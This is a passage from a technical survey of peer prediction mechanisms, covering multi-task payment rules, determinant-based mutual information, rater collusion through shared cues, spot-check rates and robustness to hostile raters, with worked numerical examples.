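The payments in the last section require the designer to know probabilities in advance, such as how often a competent plumber satisfies clients. If the same raters judge several items, the designer can do without these probabilities and use the raters' reports on different items to estimate how often they would agree by chance. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed the first such rule in 2013. The designer secretly picks a bonus item that both raters have judged and pays each a dollar if their reports on it match. The designer then compares rater 1's report on a second item with rater 2's report on a third, and takes a dollar from each rater if those reports match.

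In the running example, two honest raters comparing a left answer with a right one agree on the bonus item 80 percent of the time. On two unrelated items they match half the time, so each expects 80 − 50 = 30 cents. If both always say "left", they match on the unrelated items as well as the bonus item, so they earn nothing.

The subtraction also helps people with minority opinions. The disappointed buyer in Miller and colleagues' example expects the next buyer to be pleased with probability 0.54, but 65 percent of all buyers are pleased. If buyers review several such products, this buyer loses 11 cents on average by falsely reporting "good" (54 − 65) and earns 11 cents by honestly reporting "bad" (46 − 35). The designer does not need to know any of these numbers to set the payments.

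*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) gives a short proof for tasks with two possible answers, where the raters' honest answers are positively correlated. Raters earn more when both are honest than with any other pair of strategies, except that they earn the same if both reverse every report. Honesty is still not a dominant strategy, because if rater 2 reverses every report, an honest rater 1 loses 30 cents on average and would do better to reverse too.

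### More than two answers

With three or more possible answers, raters can sometimes gain by blurring the differences between them. Suppose two raters grade single chatbot answers as poor, good or excellent, with these joint probabilities:

| | Rater 2: poor | Rater 2: good | Rater 2: excellent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater 1: poor | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Rater 1: good | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
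| Rater 1: excellent | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Honest raters match 60 percent of the time on the same item and 34 percent on unrelated items, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays them 26 cents. If both say "good" whenever they think an answer is excellent, they match 80 percent of the time on the same item and 52 percent on unrelated items, and earn 28 cents. Merging the grades earns more because "good" from one rater and "excellent" from the other occur together 10 percent of the time, slightly more than the 9 percent expected by chance.

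Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students on a large online course platform gave each other, covering 104 questions from 17 courses. The condition that rules out profitable merging held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of the questions with more than three.

Their Correlated Agreement rule removes the incentive to merge by counting two reports as a match whenever they occur together more often than chance would produce. In the example, "good" and "excellent" now match, and honest raters earn 28 cents. No strategy earns more, because pay depends on the differences between the probabilities in the table and what chance alone would produce. Honest raters earn the sum of all the positive differences. Any other pair of strategies earns the sum of a different selection, which cannot be higher. If a rater ignores the item, the selection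 consists of whole rows or columns, each of which adds up to zero.

The new rule also pays 28 cents to raters who merge the grades, so it gives them no reason to work out whether an answer is good or excellent. Shnayder and colleagues allow this under their standard, informed truthfulness, which requires only that no strategy pay more than honesty and that rating without looking at the answer pay strictly less. They prove that for some sets of signals, no rule of this form can make honesty pay strictly more than every kind of merging, even if the designer knows all the probabilities.

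The exact guarantee requires the designer to know which pairs of signals are positively related. A designer who doesn't know this can split the items into two halves and use the reports on each half to decide what counts as a match in the other, but the guarantee is then only approximate. The number of items needed grows with the cube of the number of possible answers and with the inverse square of the tolerated error.

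### Information that processing can only destroy

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) presents a general principle behind these rules, which is to pay each rater a measure of the mutual information between that rater's reports and a peer's. Mutual information is zero when two quantities are independent and grows as one gives more information about the other. The measure must also satisfy the data processing inequality, which means that changing one quantity without looking at the other can never raise the measure.

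A rater who lies, guesses or ignores the item is processing a private signal in this sense. In the running example, Shannon's mutual information between honest raters' reports is 0.28 bits per item. If one of them reads only half the items and tosses a coin for the rest, it falls to 0.07 bits. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule also pays according to a measure of dependence, the sum of the absolute differences between the joint probabilities and those expected by chance. Here the sum is 4 × 0.15 = 0.60, and the rule pays half of it, or 0.30.

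Two raters who both swap "left" and "right" earn as much as honest ones, because the swap destroys no information. Kong and Schoenebeck show that the designer cannot prevent this without knowing the prior, as they also showed for single questions.

With very many items, the designer can estimate mutual information accurately, and honesty becomes a dominant strategy. With a fixed number of items, the estimate must be right on average for every possible set of signals, because raters respond to what they expect to earn. The probability of any sequence of d pairs of reports is a product of d entries in the table of joint probabilities, so the expected payment is a polynomial of degree at most d in those entries. Shannon mutual information contains logarithms, so no payment based on a fixed number of items can equal it on average.

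### Kong's determinant rule

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a polynomial measure of mutual information that uses the determinant of the table of joint probabilities. With two possible answers, the determinant is the product of the two entries where the reports match minus the product of the two where they differ. In the running example, this is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15. If the reports are independent, the determinant is zero.

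The designer divides the items into two groups, each with at least as many items as there are possible answers. For each group, the designer makes a table of how often each pair of reports occurred and takes the table's determinant. Each rater's payment is the product of the two determinants.

Suppose each group has two items. If both raters say "left" about one item and "right" about the other, the count table has ones on the diagonal and its determinant is 1. Honest raters in the running example produce this result with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.32. If they disagree on both items, in opposite directions, the determinant is −1, which happens with probability 0.02. In every other case the determinant is zero. Its average is therefore 0.30, twice the true determinant of 0.15. Since the groups are independent, the payment averages 0.30² = 0.09. Kong divides the payment by a constant so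 that its average is the squared true determinant, here 0.15² = 0.0225.

To see why honesty is dominant, write rater 1's strategy as a matrix S. Let a be the probability that this rater says "left" after preferring left, and b the probability of saying "left" after preferring right:

S = [ a, b ; 1 − a, 1 − b ], with det S = a − b.

If U is the table of joint probabilities for the signals, and rater 2 is honest, the table for the reports is SU. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so

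det(SU) = det(S) × det(U) = (a − b) × 0.15.

Rater 1's expected payment is therefore (a − b)² times the honest payment. It is highest when rater 1 reports honestly (a − b = 1) or reverses every report (a − b = −1). Reading half the items and tossing a coin for the rest gives a = 0.75 and b = 0.25, so the expected payment falls to a quarter of the honest payment. Always reporting "left" makes a and b equal and earns nothing.

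Rater 2's strategy multiplies the payment by another factor of the same kind, which rater 1 cannot affect. Honesty therefore maximizes rater 1's expected payment whatever rater 2 does. If rater 2 reverses every report, both group determinants change sign and their product stays the same. If rater 2 always says "left", rater 1's expected payment is zero under every strategy, so honesty only ties for best.

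The payments are erratic. With four items, honest raters in the running example receive nothing 88 percent of the time. To give them an average of 30 cents, the designer would have to pay them $3.33 about one time in ten and charge them $3.33 about one time in 80. Always saying "left" avoids that risk, so a sufficiently cautious rater would prefer it. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) studies rules under which honesty improves the whole distribution of payments, so that anyone who prefers more money to less would choose honesty, however cautious they are. No existing rule has this property for every possible correlation between raters' signals.

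### How many items a rule needs

Kong's rule needs twice as many items as there are possible answers, so four for a choice between two and ten for a five-star rating. Two papers from 2026 show that this is the minimum. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) covers payments based on mutual information for two raters and two possible answers. With three items or fewer, every such payment averages zero. With four or five, the squared determinant is the only one that doesn't, apart from rescaled versions of it, and with six or more there are others. The paper also gives a rule that needs fewer than three items on average if the number of items can vary at random.

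Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, extends the lower bound to any number of answers. The reason is fairly simple with two answers. The expected payment must be zero whenever the determinant is zero, because the reports are then independent. It can never be negative, since raters could always get zero by ignoring the items. A polynomial that is zero along a surface but doesn't change sign across it must have the square of the expression defining that surface as a factor. The square of a two-by-two determinant has degree four, so the rule needs at least four items.

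The same paper shows that the two raters must use scales of the same size. If one gives one to five stars and the other a thumbs up or down, any rule that meets these conditions with a fixed number of items pays the five-star rater zero on average. Kong offers a weaker rule that works with four items and scales of any size. It discourages raters from relabelling their answers at random or reporting without looking, but it does not discourage every other kind of misreporting.

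### A shared coin toss

All these guarantees require the items to look alike before the raters see them, so that signals on different items follow the same probabilities. Kong's proof also requires each rater to use one strategy for every item. The raters must not communicate, which in the proof means that each report depends only on the rater's own signal and private randomness. Two raters can break this last condition by basing their reports on a shared cue, without either reading an item.

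Suppose the two raters agree to toss one fair coin for each item and both report "left" for heads and "right" for tails. Both reports are then "left" with probability 0.5 and "right" with probability 0.5. The determinant is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, compared with 0.15 for honest raters, and its square is 0.0625 instead of 0.0225, so they earn almost three times as much as honest raters.

| Rule | Both honest | Both always say "left" | Both copy the coin |
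| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One dollar for matching | $0.80 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | $0.30 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Squared determinant | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Shannon's mutual information | 0.28 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

No other measure of mutual information would fix this. Aznag and colleagues prove that any table of joint probabilities can arise when both raters see the same signal and one garbles it. In the running example, both raters could see the same coin and one could misreport it 20 percent of the time. The data processing inequality, which stops a lone rater from gaining by lying, also means that garbling can never raise the payment, so raters who both report the coin accurately must earn at least as much as honest raters.

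Instead of a coin, the raters could use the first letter of the prompt, or whether the item's identification number is odd or even. Shuffling the items separately for each rater would not prevent this, because the prompt and the number move with the item. Consulting the same chatbot would also work.

Copying a coin is less profitable when some raters stay honest, because the coin tosses are unrelated to the honest reports. If each of 100 raters is compared with all the others, at least 61 must copy the coin to earn more under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule than they would if everyone were honest. Under the determinant rule, 37 are enough, because squaring gives more weight to a few strong relationships than to many weak ones.

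Raters who share signals, as described in the first section, need only two people to profit under either rule.

### Looking at several items together

A teacher grading a stack of essays may hesitate to fail all of them, and so let each grade depend on the others. Kong's proof does not cover this because it assumes that raters treat every item separately. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) shows that a single rater still cannot gain by linking grades in this way if the other raters use one strategy for all items.

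With two possible answers, left and right, and four items split into two groups of two, honesty is one of the rater's best strategies, though not the only one. If the rater preferred left on both items in a group, that group's determinant averages zero whatever the rater reports. If the rater preferred left on one and right on the other, giving the same report for both also makes the determinant zero. The rater can otherwise report the pair correctly or reverse it, and does best by making the same choice in both groups. When the rater prefers the same answer on both items in a group, misreporting them does not lower the expected payment.

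Two raters who both plan their reports across items earn much more than honest ones. If they report left, right, left, right regardless of what they see, both count tables have a determinant of 1 and each rater earns 1 every time. Honest raters average 0.09, and Frongillo calculates that even raters whose honest opinions always agreed would average only 0.25. Drawing the two groups of items at random after the raters report would lower the colluders' average to 0.67.

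Shnayder and colleagues prove that, under both Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule and Correlated Agreement, if each rater sees the items in a separate random order, varying the strategy from item to item earns no more than using the average strategy throughout. This protects against strategies based on an item's position, but not against the shared coin, because the raters tie each toss to a particular item.

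### Opinions finer than the answers

Raters usually notice more than the report form lets them say. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) models a grader who forms a numerical impression of an essay but can report only "high" or "low". Each impression is the sum of a component that all graders share and a personal error, each with mean zero and variance one.

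Suppose the designer asks graders to say "high" only when their impression is above 0.1, and pays them when their reports match. A grader whose impression is 0.11 thinks another grader will be above the threshold with probability 0.48, and so prefers to say "low". If graders just above the threshold do this, the effective threshold rises, and those just above the new one have the same reason to say "low". Frongillo and colleagues expect the threshold to keep rising until everyone says "low". A threshold of exactly zero is an equilibrium, but any small error starts the same drift.

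Subtracting chance agreement reverses the drift. About 47 percent of all impressions are above 0.1, so our grader now has a reason to say "high", as do some graders just below the line. The threshold falls back toward zero and stays there. This is better than everyone giving the same answer, but a teacher can't set a stricter standard. Frongillo and colleagues find similar limits for the determinant rule. They suggest asking for a finer report, such as low, medium or high, paying for it by Correlated Agreement, and converting it to two grades afterwards, which gives the designer more thresholds to choose from.

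### Cheap signals and costly expertise

A rater who notices several things about an item can also choose which of them to report. Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown argued in 2016 that this undermines peer prediction in general, because raters can report signals that take little effort to observe, such as an answer's length.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, describe essays that are equally likely to be good or bad. A grader who studies an essay's quality gets it right 70 percent of the time. Judging the writing style is easier, and graders get that right 90 percent of the time. Good essays are well written 80 percent of the time, and bad ones 20 percent. Anyone can see whether an essay is long, but length has nothing to do with quality. These figures determine what two graders would earn:

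| What both graders report | How often they agree | Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule | Squared determinant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 58% | $0.08 | 0.0016 |
| Writing style | 82% | $0.32 | 0.0256 |
| Length | 100% | $0.50 | 0.0625 |

The best-paid report contains no information about quality. Length works exactly like the shared coin, but the graders can find it without arranging anything.

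Honest reporting is not even an equilibrium here. If everyone else reports quality, a grader expects 8 cents for reporting quality and 9.6 cents for reporting writing style. Style is only loosely related to the other grader's opinion of quality, but this grader sees style so much more clearly than quality that it predicts that opinion better. The determinant rule gives the same incentive. The proof that honesty is dominant doesn't apply, because it assumes quality is the grader's only signal.

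Kong and Schoenebeck's remedy assumes that people who know more can predict what people who know less will say. In one example, most people guess that Florida is the US state closest to Africa. The answer is Maine, and someone who knows this can also guess that others will say Florida. Kong and Schoenebeck therefore ask graders for their own opinion and let them add the opinions that a quicker look would produce, such as a grade based on grammar alone. The designer pays more for higher levels of information, measuring what each level adds to those below it.

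In the essay example, the determinant for two honest reports of quality is 0.04. Among essays with the same standard of writing, it is still 0.0256, so careful graders still earn something. Among essays of the same length, graders who report length all give identical reports and earn nothing.

If each grader judges only a few essays, the designer must know in advance which signals take little effort to observe and how they are related. With many essays, Kong and Schoenebeck have an algorithm that learns the hierarchy of signals from the reports. Colluders can still use a cue that nobody lists among the low-effort signals. If two graders privately agree to base their opinion of quality on the third letter of each essay, the essay's length and grammar will not explain why they agree.

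### Correcting a score for an unreliable answer

In 2020, Yang Liu, Juntao Wang and Yiling Chen proposed another way to use many tasks when experts report probabilities. Their surrogate scoring rules replace the unknown outcome with an unreliable stand-in built from other people's reports, then correct the score for the stand-in's errors.

Suppose the stand-in is right 80 percent of the time, whichever the true outcome is. When it indicates "yes", the expert receives

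(0.8 × score for yes − 0.2 × score for no) / 0.6,

and when it indicates "no", the two scores change places. Under the quadratic rule, a forecast of 90 percent would earn 99 cents for "yes" and 19 cents for "no". The corrected payments are $1.26 and −8 cents. If the true outcome is "yes", the expert receives the first 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, which averages 99 cents. If it is "no", the average is 19 cents. On average, the expert is paid as if the designer knew the truth, so honesty maximizes expected pay as it does under an ordinary scoring rule.

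The designer has to estimate the error rates, and can do so from how often several people agree across many similar questions, provided their errors are independent. If they all report the result of a shared coin flip for each question, they always agree. The stand-in's estimated error rate is then zero, and the rule pays experts to forecast the coin flips.

### What raters might learn

Several of these rules have more than one equilibrium, so in 2016 Shnayder, Rafael Frongillo and David Parkes simulated which ones a population would learn. In their model, raters start with a mix of strategies, such as honesty, "always high" and "always low", and strategies that earn more than average become more common. The researchers measured how many starting mixtures end in honesty. According to a summary by Frongillo and colleagues, honesty was less robust when raters earned money simply for matching,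 and more robust under rules that use several tasks.

In the running example, suppose some raters are honest and the rest always say "left". If the designer pays for matching answers, honesty spreads only if more than 62.5 percent of raters start out honest. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, always saying "left" earns nothing, whoever the rater is paired with, so honesty spreads from any starting share. But if the rest answer each task with a shared coin flip instead, the threshold is 62.5 percent under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule and about 74 percent under the determinant rule. A simulation that includes only honest and constant answers will therefore make these rules look safer than they are.

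### Fair pay and honest pay

A payment rule can reward honesty on average and still pay individuals almost at random. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* tests whether payments reflect the accuracy of each person's reports, which matters if, for example, students receive marks for grading each other. The study simulated classes of 500 students who each graded four submissions per assignment on a scale from 0 to 10. The students differed in effort and in how generously they graded. The study ran 50 simulated semesters for each number of assignments from 1 to 15. It then repeated the test on 10,857 real grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University.

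A simple rule that penalizes student graders by the squared distance between their grade and the average grade measured accuracy best, as did a version that corrects for each grader's habits. Most peer prediction rules did poorly. Two mutual-information rules came closer to the best performers after the designer fitted a statistical model of each grader's bias and reliability.

The simple rule was also easy to exploit. In another simulation, 10 to 90 students in a class of 100 were already using a dishonest strategy when one honest student switched to it. Under the simple rule, the student usually rose in the pay ranking by shading grades toward the class average. Giving everyone a 10 also worked well once many others were doing it. One of the two fitted rules, based on Shannon's measure, gave the student essentially no gain from any strategy tested. The tests did not include shared coin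 flips or signals that take little effort to obtain, and they measured what one more student gains by joining, not what a coalition earns in total.

The study left Kong's determinant rule out of its main comparison because it would have paid every student zero. With 11 possible grades, the rule needs at least 22 submissions per grader, and students typically grade three to six per assignment.

Goran Radanovic, Boi Faltings and Radu Jurca tested a related rule that rewards a match on a rare answer more than a match on a common one. In an artificial intelligence course at EPFL, a Swiss university, students who earned extra credit under this rule graded quizzes more accurately than students under simpler rules. The experiment does not show whether the first group had become more honest or were working harder, a limitation noted in the measurement study.

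## Spot checks and reliable minorities

Under the main rules in the last section, two raters who copy a shared cue earn more than two honest raters, because the designer sees only whether their reports agree. Even a few answers that the designer already trusts can change this. In the running example, where raters choose between a left and a right answer, suppose a trusted answer matches an honest rater's report 80 percent of the time, as another honest rater's report would. Raters who collude by always saying "left" or by following a shared coin flip match the trusted answer 50 percent of the time. Raters who reverse every report match it only 20 percent of the time, so the designer can also use trusted answers to detect swapped labels, which no payment for agreement can rule out.

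A spot check compares a report with a trusted answer. Someone reliable has to produce each trusted answer, so the designer wants to know how few are needed.

### The break-even check rate

Suppose the designer checks each item with probability q and pays a bonus of b for a report that matches the trusted answer. An honest rater matches with probability a and a colluder with probability g, so honesty earns q·b·(a − g) more per item in bonuses. Colluding saves the effort of reading and may also bring in more agreement pay. Honesty therefore pays when

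q·b·(a − g) ≥ effort saved + extra agreement pay.

Suppose the firm pays each rater 10 cents when two reports match, and a rater values the effort of reading an item at 3 cents. Honest raters expect 8 cents for agreement and colluders get 10, so colluding gains a rater 2 cents in pay and saves 3 cents of effort, for a total of 5 cents an item. With a = 0.8, g = 0.5 and a bonus of $1, the designer needs q ≥ 0.05 / 0.30, which means spot-checking about one item in six.

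With a $10 bonus, the designer would need to check only one item in 60. The bonuses would still cost about 13 cents per honest report, but the designer would buy only a tenth as many trusted answers. However, raters would receive the bonus rarely, and cautious people value a rare prize at less than its average payout. Harsh fines for failed checks would also make a low check rate sufficient, but *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the designer cannot charge raters money in most real applications.

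The formula assumes that a check looks like any other item. If colluders recognise some of the checks, they can answer those honestly and cheat on the rest. In the example, the break-even rate rises to 29 percent if they recognise half the checks and 67 percent if they recognise nine in ten. If they recognise all of them, the designer has to check everything. Colluders can easily recognise checks when the designer reuses a stock of them, because raters can tell each other which items they have seen. Choosing the items at random after the reports are in prevents this, but the designer has to pay for new trusted answers each time.

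Random checks still do not stop a coalition in which one member reads the item and the others copy. Their reports are as accurate as honest ones, so g equals a and no check rate is high enough to deter them. Shared mistakes are the only sign of copying. In the example, two honest raters both fail the same check 10 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a rater and a copyist.

### Does agreement pay make things worse?

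Of the 5 cents colluders gained per item, which the checks had to offset, 2 came from the agreement pay. If the firm paid a flat fee instead, colluders would gain only the 3 cents of effort they saved, and checking 10 percent of items would be enough. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) generalizes this point into an argument against combining peer prediction with spot checks.

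In the motivating example, students grade each other's essays and teaching assistants supply a few trusted grades. Two schemes both reward a checked report for agreeing with the trusted grade. For unchecked reports, one scheme gives a constant reward and the other uses peer prediction. Under the constant-reward scheme, a student's reward does not depend on what other students do, so honesty is a dominant strategy once the check rate reaches the break-even point.

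They ask less of the peer prediction scheme, requiring only that honesty be an equilibrium that leaves no student worse off than any other equilibrium would. The designer can achieve this by checking often enough that an honest group earns at least as much as a group that copies an effortless cue, which in the example takes the 17 percent calculated above. Alternatively, the designer can check often enough that copying stops being an equilibrium. This takes 27 percent, because a rater who turns honest while the other keeps copying loses 5 cents of agreement pay as well as the 3 cents of effort. (In their model a checked report earns no agreement pay, which lowers the two figures to 16 and 23 percent.) Both approaches require more checks than the 10 percent that are enough with a flat fee.

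Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that peer prediction needs at least as many checks as the constant payment if, with no checks and no cost of effort, copying the cue is an equilibrium that pays better than honesty. They show that when the cue points to each answer equally often, as a shared coin toss does, this condition holds for every rule they knew of that works without knowledge of the prior, including Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule and Correlated Agreement.

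In the last section's essay example, graders got a higher reward for reporting length than for reporting quality. The three researchers prove that a teacher who doesn't know how the signals are distributed cannot be sure of preventing this by choosing a different rule, because the signal with the highest reward may not be the one she wants. A trusted grade helps because it is related to the signal she wants. The researchers had used checks with a constant reward in a large class for three years, and report that the system worked well.

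How much this matters depends on whether raters can coordinate. If the other rater in the example is honest, a rater who reads expects 8 cents of agreement pay, and one who always says "left" expects 5. The 3-cent difference just covers the effort of reading, so any positive check rate makes honesty an equilibrium, whereas the flat fee needs a rate of 10 percent. Agreement pay therefore reduces the checking needed to motivate raters who act alone, but increases the checking needed to break up a coalition.

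Xu and colleagues defend peer prediction by asking how much money, rather than how many checks, it takes to make raters work hard. They rate each payment rule by its "spot check equivalence", the share of items a designer would have to check to motivate raters equally well. In earlier simulations by Yichi Zhang and Grant Schoenebeck, some peer prediction rules did about as well as checking 20 percent of items, provided raters were already making a reasonable effort.

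Their raters compete for prizes according to their scores, so random noise in the scores weakens the incentive to work. In one example, two raters compete for a single prize, and effort e costs each of them e². The quality of a rater's work varies around e with a variance of 1, and the scoring method adds a further variance of σ². To sustain an effort of ξ, the prize must be at least

4ξ·√(π(σ² + 1)).

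An effort of 1 requires a prize of 7.1 under perfect scoring and 14.2 under a method with σ² = 3. Peer prediction can compete with spot checks on this measure because it uses all of a rater's reports, while spot checks cover only a sample.

Xu and colleagues say that their results refute, or at least qualify, the 2016 paper's subtitle, "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse". The results qualify it rather than refute it, because their model assumes that raters truthfully report whatever they observe, and it considers small changes in effort around a level that everyone shares. The model therefore excludes agreements to copy a cue, the behaviour that Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown wanted to prevent.

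### Making trusted answers go further

Other hybrids check only a few raters against trusted answers and use peer prediction to extend the incentive for honesty to the rest. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown describe one by Luca de Alfaro and colleagues, who arrange students in a tree. Teachers check the students at the top, and peer prediction compares each lower layer with the one above it. If the top layer is honest, the next layer does best by being honest too, and so on down the tree, so honesty is the only equilibrium. This holds only if every student knows which layer they are in.

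In *Deep Bayesian Trust*, Goel and Faltings (2018) give check items to only a few workers and work out everyone else's accuracy by comparing their answers with their peers' answers. Suppose the checks show that one worker is right 90 percent of the time, and a second worker agrees with the first on 74 percent of their common items. If their errors are independent and equally common for both answers, the second worker's accuracy x satisfies 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.74, so x is 80 percent. If the second worker instead copies every answer from the first, they always agree, and the formula gives an impossible accuracy of 112.5 percent. A designer would notice that, but a worker who copied only some answers could get a believable score while answering the other items without reading them.

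The designer can also use the reports to decide which items to check. The 2016 paper left this option for future work, and *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019) studies it. In the running example, if the designer checks every item and fines raters a dollar for each failed check, an honest rater pays an average of 20 cents per item and one who always says "left" pays 50 cents. If she checks only the items on which the two raters agree, honest raters pay 10 cents each and a colluding pair still pays 50 cents each. Colluding then costs a rater 40 cents more per item than honesty, up from 30 cents, and the designer needs a fifth fewer checks when the raters are honest.

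However, these targeted checks have no effect on a rater who always says "left" beside an honest partner, since both of them pay 10 cents. The agreement pay has to motivate that rater, and in the example it is just enough to do so. Checking 12.5 percent of agreed items is then enough to deter the pair as well. That is 10 percent of all items when raters are honest, the same as with the flat fee.

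### Finding the good ratings among the bad

Spot checks deter only raters who care about the bonus. Some may want to sabotage the result, or may be getting more money from someone else. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) ask whether a designer can still find the best items, without relying on incentives, when most ratings are worthless or meant to mislead.

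In their model, n raters judge m items. Each item's true quality is the designer's own opinion of it, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. At least a fraction α of the raters are reliable, but the designer doesn't know which ones. The others can report anything and collude, and they may know exactly how the reliable raters behave. The designer rates a few items herself and wants to select the best fraction β of all m items, for example the best tenth of a large set of chatbot answers.

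If α is below one half, the designer cannot identify the reliable raters from the reports alone. Suppose α is one fifth. The hostile raters can form four groups of the same size, each imitating the reliable raters but with the items shuffled, so that it praises a different set of answers. Agreement within each of the five groups is then equally high. However, there can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size, so the designer needs only a modest number of her own ratings to find the one that shares her taste, even when the reliable raters are a minority.

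Any two raters will probably have no items in common, so the designer can't find the groups by comparing raters in pairs. Instead, the algorithm looks for a pattern in the whole table of ratings:

1. Assign items to raters at random, about k per rater, and drop assignments where any rater or item has more than 2k. Write the ratings in a table with one row per rater and one column per item, with zeros for missing entries.
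2. For each rater, choose which items to count as that rater's favourites, allowing items to count in part. The choice should give the favourites the highest possible total rating, subject to two limits. No rater may have more than βm favourites, and the table of favourites must have a small "nuclear norm", explained below.
3. Rate about k₀ random items yourself. Score each row by how well you rated its favourites, and average the αn rows with the highest scores.
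4. Turn this average into a definite list by a random draw that favours items with a larger share. Repeat the draw until the list does about as well as the average on a second set of your own ratings.

The nuclear norm is the sum of a table's singular values, and is small when many rows follow the same few patterns. Reliable raters have the same favourites, so their rows are copies of one pattern. Limiting this norm therefore forces the algorithm to fill in each row using what similar raters said, which averages out random errors. Hostile raters can affect the rows of reliable ones only through this limit, and most of the proof shows that their influence is small. The limit on the number of favourites prevents a different attack, in which a spammer gives top marks to half the items and so gains more weight than an honest rater who praises only a tenth.

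The guarantee needs two assumptions about the reliable raters. First, their errors must be independent, so that each of their ratings is unrelated to the ratings that came before it. Hostile ratings can depend on anything, but the designer rates her own items last so that nobody can react to them. Second, the reliable raters must roughly share the designer's ranking. If she values item j above item j′ by some amount, then

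difference in her ratings ≤ L × (difference in a reliable rater's average ratings) + ε₀.

Steinhardt and colleagues call this (L, ε₀)-monotonicity. If quality is either 0 or 1 and a reliable rater agrees with the designer 80 percent of the time, the rater's average is 0.8 for a good item and 0.2 for a bad one. L is then 1/0.6, or about 1.7, and ε₀ is zero. Harsh and lenient raters can both qualify, because only the ranking matters. But if all the reliable raters favour long answers and the designer does not, the condition holds only with a large ε₀.

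Under these assumptions, the average quality of the selected items falls short of the best possible selection by at most (L + 1)ε + ε₀, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer chooses. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this requires

k ≈ (m/n) / (β·α³·ε⁴) ratings per rater, and k₀ ≈ 1 / (β·ε²) ratings by the designer.

Neither number grows with the size of the project, as long as the number of raters grows at least as fast as the number of items. The weakness is the amount of work required. With as many raters as items, α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the first expression comes to 12.5 million ratings per rater and the second to 1,000 ratings by the designer. Steinhardt and colleagues think the first can probably be improved, perhaps so that it grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε⁴. They show that the second is close to the minimum when α is no larger than β.

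The guarantee also applies only to the average. With L = 1.7 and ε = 0.1, the permitted shortfall is 0.27, so a list of 1,000 items could contain about 270 bad items in place of good ones. A coalition that only wants to get one particular item onto the list might well succeed.

### Honest raters beside hostile ones

Steinhardt and colleagues assume that some raters are reliable, and they pay nobody. In practice, those reliable raters may be ordinary people who respond to pay. If the designer pays them for agreement, hostile raters can corrupt the data and also remove the incentive to be honest, because a rater who expects hostile raters among the others may no longer gain by telling the truth. Several papers work out how many hostile raters a payment rule can withstand before this happens.

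Liu and Wei (2020), in *Incentives for Federated Learning*, study a company that collects trained classifiers from its users instead of their data, and pays for them by Correlated Agreement. Let J be one minus the sum of a classifier's error rates on the two possible answers, so that J is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a useless one. If a fraction h of participants is hostile, the rule still rewards honesty as long as

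(1 − h)/h > J of the best possible classifier / J of an honest peer.

If honest peers are as accurate as the best classifier, the rule tolerates any hostile share h below one half. If the peers are right 80 percent of the time (J = 0.6) and the best classifier is right 95 percent of the time (J = 0.9), h must be below 40 percent.

The threshold assumes that hostile participants do the most damage they can, by reporting the opposite of the best classifier's answer. If a fraction h of participants are hostile, an honest participant's expected reward from a randomly chosen peer is (1 − h) × 0.6 − h × 0.9, which reaches zero at 40 percent. The reward may stop justifying the effort of honest reporting well before that, since with 30 percent hostile participants it is a quarter of what it would be with none.

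Liu and Wei tested the rule with 30 percent hostile participants. In recognising handwritten digits, classifiers that misreported more still scored lower. The pattern was less consistent on photographs, where the two honest classifiers were right only 62 and 77 percent of the time.

Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021), in *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, aim for a stronger guarantee. Whatever the hostile raters do, the other raters should earn almost as much by reporting honestly as they could with any pattern of reporting, and strictly more than they would by reporting without looking. The simplest approach is to pay each rater the estimated mutual information between their reports and those of a random peer. Even with many items and raters, honest raters can then earn less than the best possible pay by up to four times the hostile share. In the running example, honest raters earn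 0.30 on the paper's scale, so the guarantee becomes empty when 7.5 percent of raters are hostile.

Their better rule compares a rater with each peer on a separate batch of items, so each hostile rater can corrupt only one batch. An algorithm by Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant then estimates the relationship between honest reports despite the bad batches. As the number of items grows, the shortfall shrinks to zero, but the proof holds only if at most one rater in 900 is hostile. A better algorithm for learning from corrupted batches would automatically raise this limit.

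The proof also assumes that the raters who respond to pay choose their reports separately, using only their own signals. It therefore covers interference by saboteurs, but not the case where these raters copy a shared cue themselves.

*It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) considers people paid to verify computations for a blockchain, such as the training of a machine learning model. If nobody cheats, a verifier does best to report "valid" without checking, and once all verifiers do so, cheating becomes profitable again. The system therefore plants harmless "flags" in a known share of the computations. Like spot checks, flags give verifiers a reason to check, although the payments depend only on how verifiers compare with each other.

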